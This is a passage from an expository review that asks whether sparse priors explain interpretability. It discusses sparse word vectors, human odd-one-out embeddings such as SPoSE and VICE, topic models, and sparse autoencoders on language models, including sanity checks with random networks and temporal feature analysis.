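Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, tested an L1 penalty without the non-negativity constraint. They used sparse coding to convert four sets of dense word vectors into vectors with 10 to 20 times as many dimensions, in which more than 90% of the values were zero. They tested the 25 dimensions whose values varied most in each set, dense and sparse, which gave 100 questions for each type of vector. All three judges did better on the sparse vectors, and their average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, so sparse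 coding can help even when values may be negative.

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained an autoencoder on 15,000 word vectors. It resembles an SAE, but each of its 1,000 hidden values lies between 0 and 1, and two penalties replace the L1 penalty. The first applies when a dimension's average value across words exceeds 0.15. The second adds z(1 − z) for each hidden value z, which pushes values towards 0 or 1 because it is zero at both and largest at 0.5.

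They tested all 300 dense dimensions and a random 300 of the 1,000 sparse ones. Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. For comparison, they also tested vectors made with the L1 method of Faruqui and colleagues, which they describe as sparse and non-negative.

| Source | Original vectors | Dense | L1 sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Four sets combined | 57% | 71% | not tested |
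| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

Judges did far better with SPINE than with L1 sparse coding, although both methods produce sparse vectors. If the L1 vectors were also non-negative, as the description implies, neither sparsity nor non-negativity explains the gap. One likely reason is that Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human judgement, while Faruqui and colleagues had chosen theirs to do well on a word-similarity task. The comparison also used L1 vectors with 1,000 dimensions, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had used 3,000 for GloVe.

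The form of the sparsity penalty may also matter. When Subramanian and colleagues used an L1 penalty in their autoencoder, the autoencoder's automatic coherence score was lower at the same reconstruction error. They point out that the L1 penalty doesn't depend on how activity is spread across dimensions. If every word has one active value of 1, the penalty is the same whether all words share a single dimension or half of them use another.

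The L1 vectors scored 71% in one study and 28% to 42% in the other, so we can't compare absolute scores between studies. The choice of dimensions may explain much of the difference, because one team tested the dimensions that varied most and the other tested random ones.

The dense baselines also have a disadvantage. Word2vec and GloVe learn from dot products between vectors, which stay the same if we rotate all the vectors together. The individual axes of a dense word vector are therefore close to arbitrary, and we shouldn't expect them to mean anything. A fairer comparison would first rotate the dense vectors to make their axes as interpretable as possible. Subramanian and colleagues mention earlier work that did this, but they did not include that method in their test.

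A fair comparison would also keep the number of dimensions the same. Faruqui and colleagues made sparse vectors of the original length by setting all but the larger values to zero, but they compared these only on language tasks, not in the experiment with judges.

People's performance also depends on what else they see. *Word Equations* (2020) labeled each dimension of its word vectors with a word. Judges who saw this label as a hint found the intruder significantly more often than judges did for an ordinary sparse-coding baseline. It is difficult to tell how much of this improvement came from better dimensions and how much came from the labels.

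### Which object is the odd one out?

People's descriptions of things tend to be sparse. When asked to list the properties of a city such as Pittsburgh, they might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but not that it lacks a Statue of Liberty. Subramanian and colleagues cite such lists as a reason to prefer sparse, non-negative representations. However, people also leave out true properties that are too obvious or irrelevant to mention, such as that you can throw a tomato, so the lists may be sparser than people's knowledge.

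In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), Zheng, Baker and colleagues asked people to compare photographs instead of using lists. Participants saw three objects at a time and chose the one least like the other two. The photographs showed 1,854 kinds of objects, and the team collected about 1.45 million choices, covering 0.13% of all possible triplets.

They then fitted a model called SPoSE, short for sparse positive similarity embedding. It gives each object a vector x of non-negative values and assumes that the probability of pairing objects i and j is proportional to exp(xᵢ · xⱼ). Suppose there are only two dimensions, "red" and "throwable", with these values:

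- tomato = (1, 1)
- lipstick = (2, 0)
- rock = (0, 1)

The dot products are 2 for tomato and lipstick, 1 for tomato and rock, and 0 for lipstick and rock. The model predicts that people will pair the tomato with the lipstick 67% of the time, pair it with the rock 24% of the time, and leave the tomato out 9% of the time.

SPoSE also puts an L1 penalty on the values, which corresponds to an exponential prior, the positive half of a Laplace distribution. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and discarded those that the penalty had shrunk to nearly zero, which left 49. The model predicted 63.7% of new choices correctly. Random guessing would get 33%, and people disagree with one another so often that no model could exceed about 67.3%.

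Martin Hebart and colleagues published a fuller study with the same method in 2020. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) reports that participants easily and consistently labelled most of the study's 49 dimensions, with names such as "food-related" and "red". In another experiment, participants saw only example images from the two ends of a dimension and rated new objects along it. These ratings predicted how similar other people would find pairs of objects. The ratings are better evidence than labels alone, because people had to understand a dimension well enough to apply it to new objects.

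SPoSE's representations are much less sparse than a typical SAE's. The median object had 14 non-zero values out of 49, although 6 to 11 were enough for 95% to 99% of the model's predictive performance. SPoSE also has far fewer dimensions than objects, so its success is weak evidence about overcomplete dictionaries.

### Was the sparsity in people or in the model?

SPoSE's predictions also depend only on dot products, so rotated dimensions such as "partly red, partly food-related" would fit the choices equally well. The data therefore can't show that people use the 49 axes that the L1 penalty and non-negativity constraint select.

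This would also make a fair test easy to design. We could rotate the 49 dimensions at random, ask people to label the result, and compare their answers with those for the original dimensions. Both versions would have the same number of dimensions and the same accuracy. Zheng and colleagues instead compared the original dimensions with vectors learned from text. The best dense vectors predicted 49.3% of choices, and the best sparse ones, from NNSE, predicted 49.1% on a smaller set. Neither had been fitted to the choices, so their lower accuracy isn't evidence for or against sparsity.

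Non-negativity alone can often determine the axes. Suppose one object is only food-related, (1, 0), and another is only red, (0, 1). The constraint rules out turning the axes by any angle between 0 and 90 degrees, because this would give one of the objects a negative value. If every object has some of both properties, as with (2, 1) and (1, 2), we can turn the axes by up to 27 degrees in either direction without creating negative values. An L1 penalty would then be lowest at the largest allowed turn, where the sum of the values falls from 6 to 5.37.

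*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested a method with the non-negativity constraint but no L1 penalty. The method starts from a table of similarities between objects and approximates each similarity by the dot product of two non-negative vectors. Here, the similarity of two objects was the share of triplets in which people paired them. On these human judgements, the method was almost as accurate with 35 dimensions as SPoSE was with 66. The dimensions also looked interpretable, although Mahner and colleagues judged this by inspecting them.

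So readable dimensions may not require an explicit sparsity penalty. But non-negative factorisations tend to be somewhat sparse anyway, so this doesn't show that sparsity is irrelevant. As the two-object examples would lead us to expect, the method recovered the true dimensions well in simulations when each object belonged to only a few of them, and less well when every object belonged to all of them to some degree.

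Mahner and colleagues also warn that a model with too many dimensions can use the extra ones to fit noise, and that these extra dimensions may still look meaningful. People may therefore see a theme that isn't in the data.

According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, the developers of SPoSE only hypothesised that sparsity and non-negativity together made its dimensions interpretable. Later work sometimes treats this as established. For example, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) states that L1 regularisation ensures interpretable dimensions.

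### A spike-and-slab prior

*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) checked whether SPoSE's exponential prior suited SPoSE's own results. The values in the two most important dimensions were not exponentially distributed. Most objects had values near zero, and the rest were spread over a wide range. This makes sense if whether a property applies to an object is separate from how much it matters. "Made of metal" is irrelevant to a flamingo, but among metal objects it can matter a little or a lot.

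VICE therefore uses a spike-and-slab prior. This resembles the earlier spike at zero, but the spike is a narrow Gaussian and the slab is a wide one. VICE also estimates how uncertain each value is, and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values confidently above zero.

On the 1,854 objects, VICE found an average of 44 dimensions across 20 random seeds, compared with 52 for SPoSE. A dimension counted as reproducible if its average correlation with its best match in the other runs exceeded 0.8. 87% of VICE's dimensions were reproducible, compared with 81% of SPoSE's. The difference was larger for a dataset of 36 foods, where VICE found 5 dimensions with 87% reproducibility and SPoSE found 16 with 63%. For adjectives, the two methods did not differ significantly in the average number of dimensions or in average reproducibility.

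With the full training data, SPoSE and VICE were about equally accurate. With only 5% of it, SPoSE did little better than chance and VICE did much better. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, since a prior has more influence when there is less evidence. But VICE also changed the method of inference and the rule for discarding dimensions, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the spike-and-slab prior.

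It is also unclear whether the new prior made the dimensions easier to understand. Muttenthaler and colleagues consider them equally interpretable because the constraints are similar, and they show convincing examples, but they did not test this with people.

The number of dimensions depends on the method and the amount of data, so none of these totals is a count of the dimensions in the human mind. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* reports that SPoSE's total rose from 49 to 66 with roughly three times as many judgements. The last two rows below come from that larger collection.

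| Source | Assumptions | Dimensions | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | L1, non-negative | 49 | 63.7% |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Spike and slab, non-negative | 44 | 63.8% |
| Mahner and colleagues, SPoSE | L1, non-negative | 66 | 64.1% |
| Mahner and colleagues, own method | Non-negative only | 35 | 64.0% |

Researchers have also used odd-one-out choices to study materials. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive", from 1.8 million judgements of photographs.

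### When language models make the choices

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which can also process images, on the odd-one-out game with the same 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), SPoSE produced 66 dimensions for each model and 66 for people. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". They also aligned well with the human dimensions and with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

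This suggests that the models judge similarity much as people do, which is not very surprising for systems trained on human text. It doesn't show that they represent objects sparsely, because Du and colleagues applied SPoSE to the models' answers, not their activations, and SPoSE imposes the same two constraints whether people or models make the choices. An SAE trained on the same models' activations might find quite different features.

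### Better predictions, less coherent topics

If sparse features are interpretable because the sparse prior describes the data well, we might expect better probabilistic models to be more interpretable in general. Chang and colleagues found that this can fail. They fitted three topic models to 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia, using 50, 100 or 150 topics. The models make different assumptions about the mixture of topics in a document:

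- Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) has no prior on the mixture.
- Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) has a prior under which topics are nearly independent.
- The correlated topic model (CTM) has a prior that allows some topics to occur together more often than others.

CTM was generally the best at predicting the words in articles the models had not seen. It gave the words that appeared the best average rank in five of the six comparisons, and the highest log likelihood in three. Its largest advantage was on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where it gave each word about 4% more probability than LDA did.

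Eight crowd workers then took the word-intrusion test for each topic. CTM's topics did worst, and LDA's did best in most cases. Models with higher likelihood tended to have lower intrusion scores. Chang and colleagues suggest that models with more topics predict better but divide the subject matter too finely for people. But Subramanian and colleagues found that using 2,000 or more dimensions made word vectors easier to interpret.

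The test may be partly unfair to CTM. An intruder comes from another topic, and it may fit in well if that topic is closely related to the one being tested. But CTM also did worst in a second test, in which people saw the beginning of an article and four topics, and had to find the topic that didn't belong. That topic had a low probability for the article, so it was less likely to be closely related to the others. However, scores in the second test depend on the exact probabilities each model gives to topics, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

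A model can have a high likelihood despite incoherent topics, because likelihood depends only on the final word probabilities, after the model has mixed its topics. One LDA topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight judges chose "taxis" as the intruder even though it belonged to the topic. If articles about city politics often mention taxis, including the word could improve the model's predictions while making the topic harder for people to recognise.

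These results are not direct evidence against sparsity. The LDA prior in the experiment treated all mixtures of topics as equally likely, so it did not favour sparse ones, and CTM differed from it mainly in allowing correlations. Allowing correlations corrects an assumption that is false for most human concepts, but here it improved the predictions without making the topics more coherent. The same caution applies to the marginal likelihoods that Berkes and colleagues used to choose between priors for photographs. They can show which prior predicts images better, but we would still have to ask people which atoms they understand.

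## What do interpretability scores of language-model features show?

Much of the case for SAEs on language models comes from automated interpretability scores. In 2023, two teams found that SAE features scored well above neurons and other directions in the same activations. Later controls made these results harder to interpret by showing that SAEs can also score well on untrained networks, and that SAEs with partly random weights can score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

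### The 2023 comparisons

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained L1-penalised SAEs on the small language models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared SAE features with single neurons, random directions, and PCA and ICA components. For 150 features from each method, they scored how well GPT-4's descriptions predicted how strongly the features activated on other text. SAE features had by far the highest average score in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the last layer.

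Many features were poorly explained, even though the average score was high relative to other methods. The first five features in layer 1, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the second (−0.11) as "actions performed by a subject or object" and the third (0.55) as the letter W and words beginning with it.

Part of a score like this can come from a coarse distinction. The scorer sees some excerpts on which the feature fires strongly and others chosen at random. Bricken and colleagues point out that, for a sparse feature, this mostly tests whether the scorer can tell strong firing from none. Suppose a feature's activation alternates between 2 and 4 in half of the excerpts and is always 0 in the other half. Predicting 3 throughout the first half and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.90 with the actual activations, although it explains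 none of the variation within an excerpt.

In Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model, a rater scored the interpretability of 162 features and neurons. The rater saw examples from the whole range of firing strengths and scored parts of that range separately, giving 412 scores in all. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Descriptions written by Anthropic's model Claude also predicted the firing of features better than that of neurons. When Claude used the descriptions to predict which next tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

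The team left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they never or almost never fired. For the rest, the labels fit strong activations better than weak ones, which might mean that some atoms point slightly away from the directions they should represent.

The ranking also held on a larger model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored the public Gemma Scope SAEs and found their features significantly more interpretable than neurons, principal components and single coordinates of the residual stream.

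None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the sparsity penalty. SAE features differ from the alternatives in their directions and in having a learned offset that sets weak activations to zero. For neurons and random directions, Cunningham and colleagues only set negative values to zero, so a typical random direction might fire on about half of all tokens. A feature that fires that often is hard to describe, whatever its direction.

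Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty in another experiment. They used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with a name from earlier in the text. They then copied feature values from a version of the text with a different name, and counted how many they had to copy before the model's predictions changed to match. SAE features required fewer copies than principal components, and fewer than features from an autoencoder trained without the penalty. This shows that the penalty concentrates the relevant information in fewer features. But a sparse code has few non-zero values to copy anyway, and the experiment did not measure whether people could describe the features.

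### Networks with random weights

If high scores show that an SAE has found what a network learned, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active atoms per token on the normal models and on four altered versions:

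- Step 0: the model's original weights, before any training.
- Everything randomised: Gaussian noise replaces each weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- Embeddings kept: the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at its input, and the matching weights at its output.
- Noise control: the weights are the trained ones, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random input vector. The word "dog" then looks different to the model each time it appears.

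The study scored 100 features from each SAE using fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as models grew.

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The text may already contain sparse structure, which a random network preserves, or the random network may create sparse structure of its own.

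The argument for preservation is simple when a layer only multiplies by a matrix W. If the input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a sparse code, then the output is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The dictionary has changed from D to WD, but the code z is the same. Heap and colleagues also compressed three sparse factors into two dimensions and passed them through a small random network with ReLUs. The output still looked like a combination of sparse factors.

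In language, the most obvious sparse factor is the token. Each position in a text holds one of about 50,000 tokens, and even an untrained model gives each token its own input vector. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on one word, and such a feature is easy to describe. The number of atoms may partly explain why the gap narrowed in larger models. Heap and colleagues used 64 atoms per dimension, so their SAEs had about 33,000 atoms for the smallest model, which is fewer than the number of tokens, and about 262,000 for the largest.

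To test whether random networks create sparse structure, they trained SAEs on toy data made from sparse factors and on Gaussian noise, before and after passing each through a random two-layer network. Before the network, the SAE needed a much less sparse code to reconstruct the noise as accurately as it did the toy data. After the network, the difference was small, so the random network had apparently made its output fairly sparse regardless of the input.

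Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more, but their noise control supports the first, at least for interpretability scores. When they broke the link between a word and its input vector, the scores fell almost to chance. A network might turn noise into sparse activations, but a description based on text can predict those activations only if they depend consistently on the text.

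### Dictionaries with random parts

A different control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this after noticing how little atoms moved early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its atoms were still close to their random starting directions. The team built three baselines:

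- Frozen decoder: the atoms are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- Frozen encoder: a fixed random direction determines what each feature responds to. The SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the atoms.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several tests. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the excerpts that activated it most strongly, then predicted which of 100 new excerpts would activate it. Half of the new excerpts did. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from other text, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that feature alone. Causal editing copies feature values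 from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The aim in this example is to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

The baselines' headline scores were close to those of trained SAEs: 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The table gives the results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active atoms per token.

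| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The good probing score came from the frozen decoder, and the good editing score came from the soft-frozen decoder. Across different layers, models and SAE designs, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

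The gaps also look larger against more realistic baselines. Guessing gives 0.50 on sparse probing, but Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 on the same layer by reading coordinates of the residual stream directly. The soft-frozen decoder and frozen encoder did about as well as this baseline, which uses no SAE. The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, this test hardly distinguished a trained SAE, which scored 0.527, from a frozen version that explained none of the variance and scored 0.485.

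Interpretability depends heavily on which part of the SAE is random. A description predicts when a feature fires, and the encoder determines when it fires. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen-decoder SAEs both have trained encoders, so their features can still learn to respond to something meaningful. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, which suggests that most random firing patterns are hard to describe, even when they are sparse.

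The soft-frozen atoms are also less random than they sound, because training can align each one substantially with a factor. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An atom can therefore represent a direction partially without reaching it, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to reach a given direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, as random directions in that space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

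Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible cosine with a new direction to about 0.31, lowered the sparse probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The soft-frozen SAE with the 0.8 limit scored 0.88 on interpretability. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an atom is right, because the atom can be far from the true direction while its feature remains easy to describe.

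Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly, on synthetic data with 3,200 independent factors in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of atoms and sparsity. When all factors were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the factors. One of these three, which limits the number of active atoms per batch instead of per input, matched only 3 factors with a cosine above 0.8.

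TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the factors, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues think the other designs' softer limits on sparsity left room for alternative solutions. When some factors were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other designs 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones, although all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

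### Can other tests tell the difference?

Lamsiyah and colleagues note that randomizing the network and randomizing parts of the SAE test different sources of apparent interpretability. Heap and colleagues tested whether the network had to learn anything for features to seem interpretable, and Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of the SAE had to be trained. A reply to one result may therefore not address the other.

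Karvonen and colleagues responded to the first challenge with a wider range of tests. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 atoms on one layer of Pythia-1B, using versions of the model from before and after its training. The SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, but significantly higher on most tests that use labelled concepts.

One of these tests starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The experimenters remove the features most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising profession in balanced data. This works only if the SAE represents gender and profession separately. On this test and on sparse probing, the SAEs for the untrained model did about as well as reading the activations directly, or worse.

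This is good evidence that trained networks yield features that untrained ones do not, but some of the difference comes from the activations themselves. A classifier given the whole activation was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. The untrained network evidently preserves a lot of information about the text, so its SAE could in principle have found some of the same concepts. The untrained model scored higher on another test, which measures whether removing one concept's features leaves other concepts intact. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the untrained model's classifiers started from a much lower accuracy.

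The interpretability test may have shown only a small difference partly because it is easy. The judge sees 14 excerpts for each feature, 10 of them chosen at random. A rare feature fires on almost none of the random excerpts, so a judge who always answered "does not fire" would be right about 71% of the time. Features for a single word are also easy to judge, since the judge only needs to look for the word. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using harder negative examples and checking whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones. For example, the excerpts for a feature described as responding to legal uses of "court" should include some about tennis courts.

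Heap and colleagues propose measuring how abstract a feature is by the entropy of its firing across different tokens. A feature that fires only on "span" has zero entropy, while one that fires equally on 16 different tokens has 4 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth, so the features stayed close to individual words.

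However, high entropy alone does not show that a feature is good. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its features fired on arbitrary, unrelated tokens. Low entropy can also be appropriate, as in a feature for apostrophes. High entropy is more informative when the feature fires on many different tokens and still has an accurate description. Neither the randomised models nor the noise control seems to produce many such features.

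Bricken and colleagues' SAE had three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The team eventually found that it responds to strings that decode to readable text. This property can't be recognized from any single token, so it would be surprising to find such a feature in a random network. An automated explainer might also have missed the rule and given the feature a low score.

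Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that words and many concepts in text are sparse to begin with, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be. If so, it is unusually easy for an SAE to find describable features in language even when the network has learned nothing.

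Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different random starts and found a median correlation of 0.72 between each SAE feature and its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the features do not depend on one particular training run. However, a feature that fires on one word would reappear in any network that processes the same text, even an untrained one, so agreement between networks does not establish that features reflect what the networks learned.

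### Testing for false discoveries

An average score also doesn't tell us which individual features to trust. If a researcher searches 32,768 features for one related to sentiment, many will correlate with it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. The method compares each real feature with an artificial copy:

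1. Generate copies that have the same correlations with one another, and with the other features, as the originals do. The copies contain no information about sentiment beyond what the originals provide.
2. Train a classifier on the originals and copies together.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the original's weight. If the feature is irrelevant, the result is equally likely to be positive or negative.
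4. Choose a threshold t and keep the features whose result is at least t. The number of results at or below −t estimates how many of these are false discoveries.

Enkhbayar analysed 4,096 sentences from film reviews with an SAE for Pythia-70M and tested the 512 features with the highest average activity. The method kept 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so we expect no more than about 13 of the 129 to be irrelevant.

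The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A good feature for Arabic script should fail a test of relevance to film reviews. The method also limits how many irrelevant features it keeps, but not how many relevant ones it misses.

The guarantee requires knowing how the features are distributed, but Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the features were Gaussian, when SAE coefficients have a spike at zero. Choosing the most active features also selected some that are hardly sparse. Seven of the ten with the highest results fired on more than half of the inputs.

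A feature could pass the test even if the network had not learned it. An untrained network preserves information about which words are in a sentence, so a feature for "terrible" in such a network could pass. The method helps narrow the search for features related to a particular task, but measuring what training contributed would require a comparison with an untrained network.

### Which links do the scores support?

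The scores support the fourth link more than the others. Many features match something people can describe, across different models, judges and scoring methods. But the match can be trivial, because a feature that responds to a single word can be described by naming that word. A feature can also be easy to describe without being one of the network's learned factors.

The first link is that few factors are active at a time, and the random-network results suggest that some of this sparsity comes from the text. If so, a sparse prior could fit a network's activations reasonably well before training, and a high score would mainly reflect the structure of language.

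The scores are weak evidence for the second and third links, that the network encodes factors as directions and that sparse learning recovers them. Soft-frozen atoms can be far from any factor's direction and still belong to describable features. Explanations also worked at least as well for the features of O'Neill and colleagues' deeper encoder as for those of a simpler one, although the language model itself might be unable to read the deeper encoder's features. So we can't tell from a score whether the network uses a feature. Interventions and predictions about the next token are better evidence for that.

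The scores also don't show that the sparse prior makes features describable. Heap and colleagues used the same sparsity limit for trained and random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues matched the sparsity of their baselines to that of the trained SAEs, so neither experiment tests what happens without sparsity. ICA, which seeks independent rather than sparse factors, matched the SAE's score in one layer of Pythia-70M. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparser codes often scored higher on interpretability, which suggests that sparsity helps. But a description has fewer cases to cover when a feature fires rarely, so the score could rise even if the prior were a poor model of the activations.

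## Does a better prior give more interpretable features?

If SAE features are interpretable because the sparse prior describes activations well, a more accurate prior should make them more interpretable. Since 2025, several teams have built SAEs with different assumptions about time, geometry, hierarchy or uncertainty, which lets us check this prediction. Some of these SAEs recovered structure that ordinary SAEs miss, but there is little evidence that their individual features are easier to name.

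### Tokens are not independent

An SAE's prior assumes that neighbouring tokens are independent and that all inputs are equally sparse. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared these two assumptions with real activations.

Activations in the two language models they studied don't fit either assumption. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position in the text, which suggests that the models accumulate information as they process it. Activations also overlapped heavily with earlier ones. A combination of the previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current one, whereas 500 random directions would account for only about 22% in a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma-2-2B. The combination is chosen to fit the current activation, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how well earlier activations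 predict it.

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which assumes independence only for what is new at each token:

1. An encoder turns the current activation and all earlier ones into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the earlier codes, giving the most relevant ones the most weight. This average is the predictive code.
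3. The decoder turns the predictive code into a predicted activation, and the method subtracts this from the actual one.
4. An ordinary SAE encoder turns the remainder into a sparse "novel" code.
5. The reconstruction is the sum of the two parts, using the same dictionary for both. Training minimises the reconstruction error, with a sparsity constraint on the novel code only.

If a story has described a storm for several sentences and the next word is "boat", we expect the predictive code to represent the storm and the novel code to represent the boat.

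On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as the best standard SAE. The new prior barely affected reconstruction, but it changed how the codes of different tokens relate to one another.

One test used 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events. Predictive codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two tokens from different events. Standard SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. When Lubana and colleagues clustered the SAE codes for a children's story, they mostly got clusters of repeated words, such as "and", instead of events.

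Another test used garden-path sentences, which initially mislead readers. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun but is a verb. Clusters of the SAE codes matched the misleading reading, while clusters of the predictive codes matched the correct one. The team also compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the codes for subject, verb and object were about the same in both versions for predictive codes, but not for SAE codes. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predictive code for the verb is an average of the codes for earlier words and would probably resemble the subject in either version.

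The team drew two-dimensional maps of the codes from 1,000 conversations. Only the predictive codes clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. These codes also followed a fairly smooth path through a conversation, scoring about 2 on a measure of how winding the path is, compared with 25 to 30 for standard SAEs.

Some of this smoothness follows from the design. Suppose the predictive code were a plain average of the codes for the last 20 tokens, and those codes were unrelated. Neighbouring averages would still share 19 of their 20 terms and have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The event boundaries are better evidence, since a plain average would blur them. To keep them sharp, the attention layer has to learn to give little weight to tokens before each boundary.

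The most convincing test used a structure that the model could only have learned from context. The team arranged words such as "apple" and "car" in a small random graph and gave Gemma-2-2B a long list of words generated by a random walk on the graph. The layout of the graph was clearly visible in the predictive codes but only partly visible in the SAE codes. The team then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another word in the graph. With predictive codes, the replacement changed the model's predictions in the way the graph implied for four of the nine words. It did not work with any of the other codes.

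These tests compare whole codes rather than individual features. The predictive code isn't sparse, and nobody has shown that people can name its parts. The novel code's features, such as optimism and slang, looked about as readable as ordinary SAE features, but the team judged this by inspection. A better temporal prior therefore revealed concepts such as "the current event" without giving each one its own feature.

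The best prior may also depend on the layer. In a late layer of a Llama model, the predictive part no longer dominated the code. Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard SAEs may suit late layers, where the model has to select the next token. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a stronger assumption, that high-level variables stay roughly constant throughout a sequence while low-level ones change. This seems reasonable for the language or style of a text but less so for the events of a story.

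### The shape of a concept

An SAE's encoder also limits which concepts its features can match. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes common encoders as computing a linear reading for each feature, then moving these readings to the nearest allowed code. A ReLU allows any code without negative values, while TopK also limits the number of non-zero values to k. In Bayesian terms, the codes an encoder doesn't allow have a prior probability of zero.

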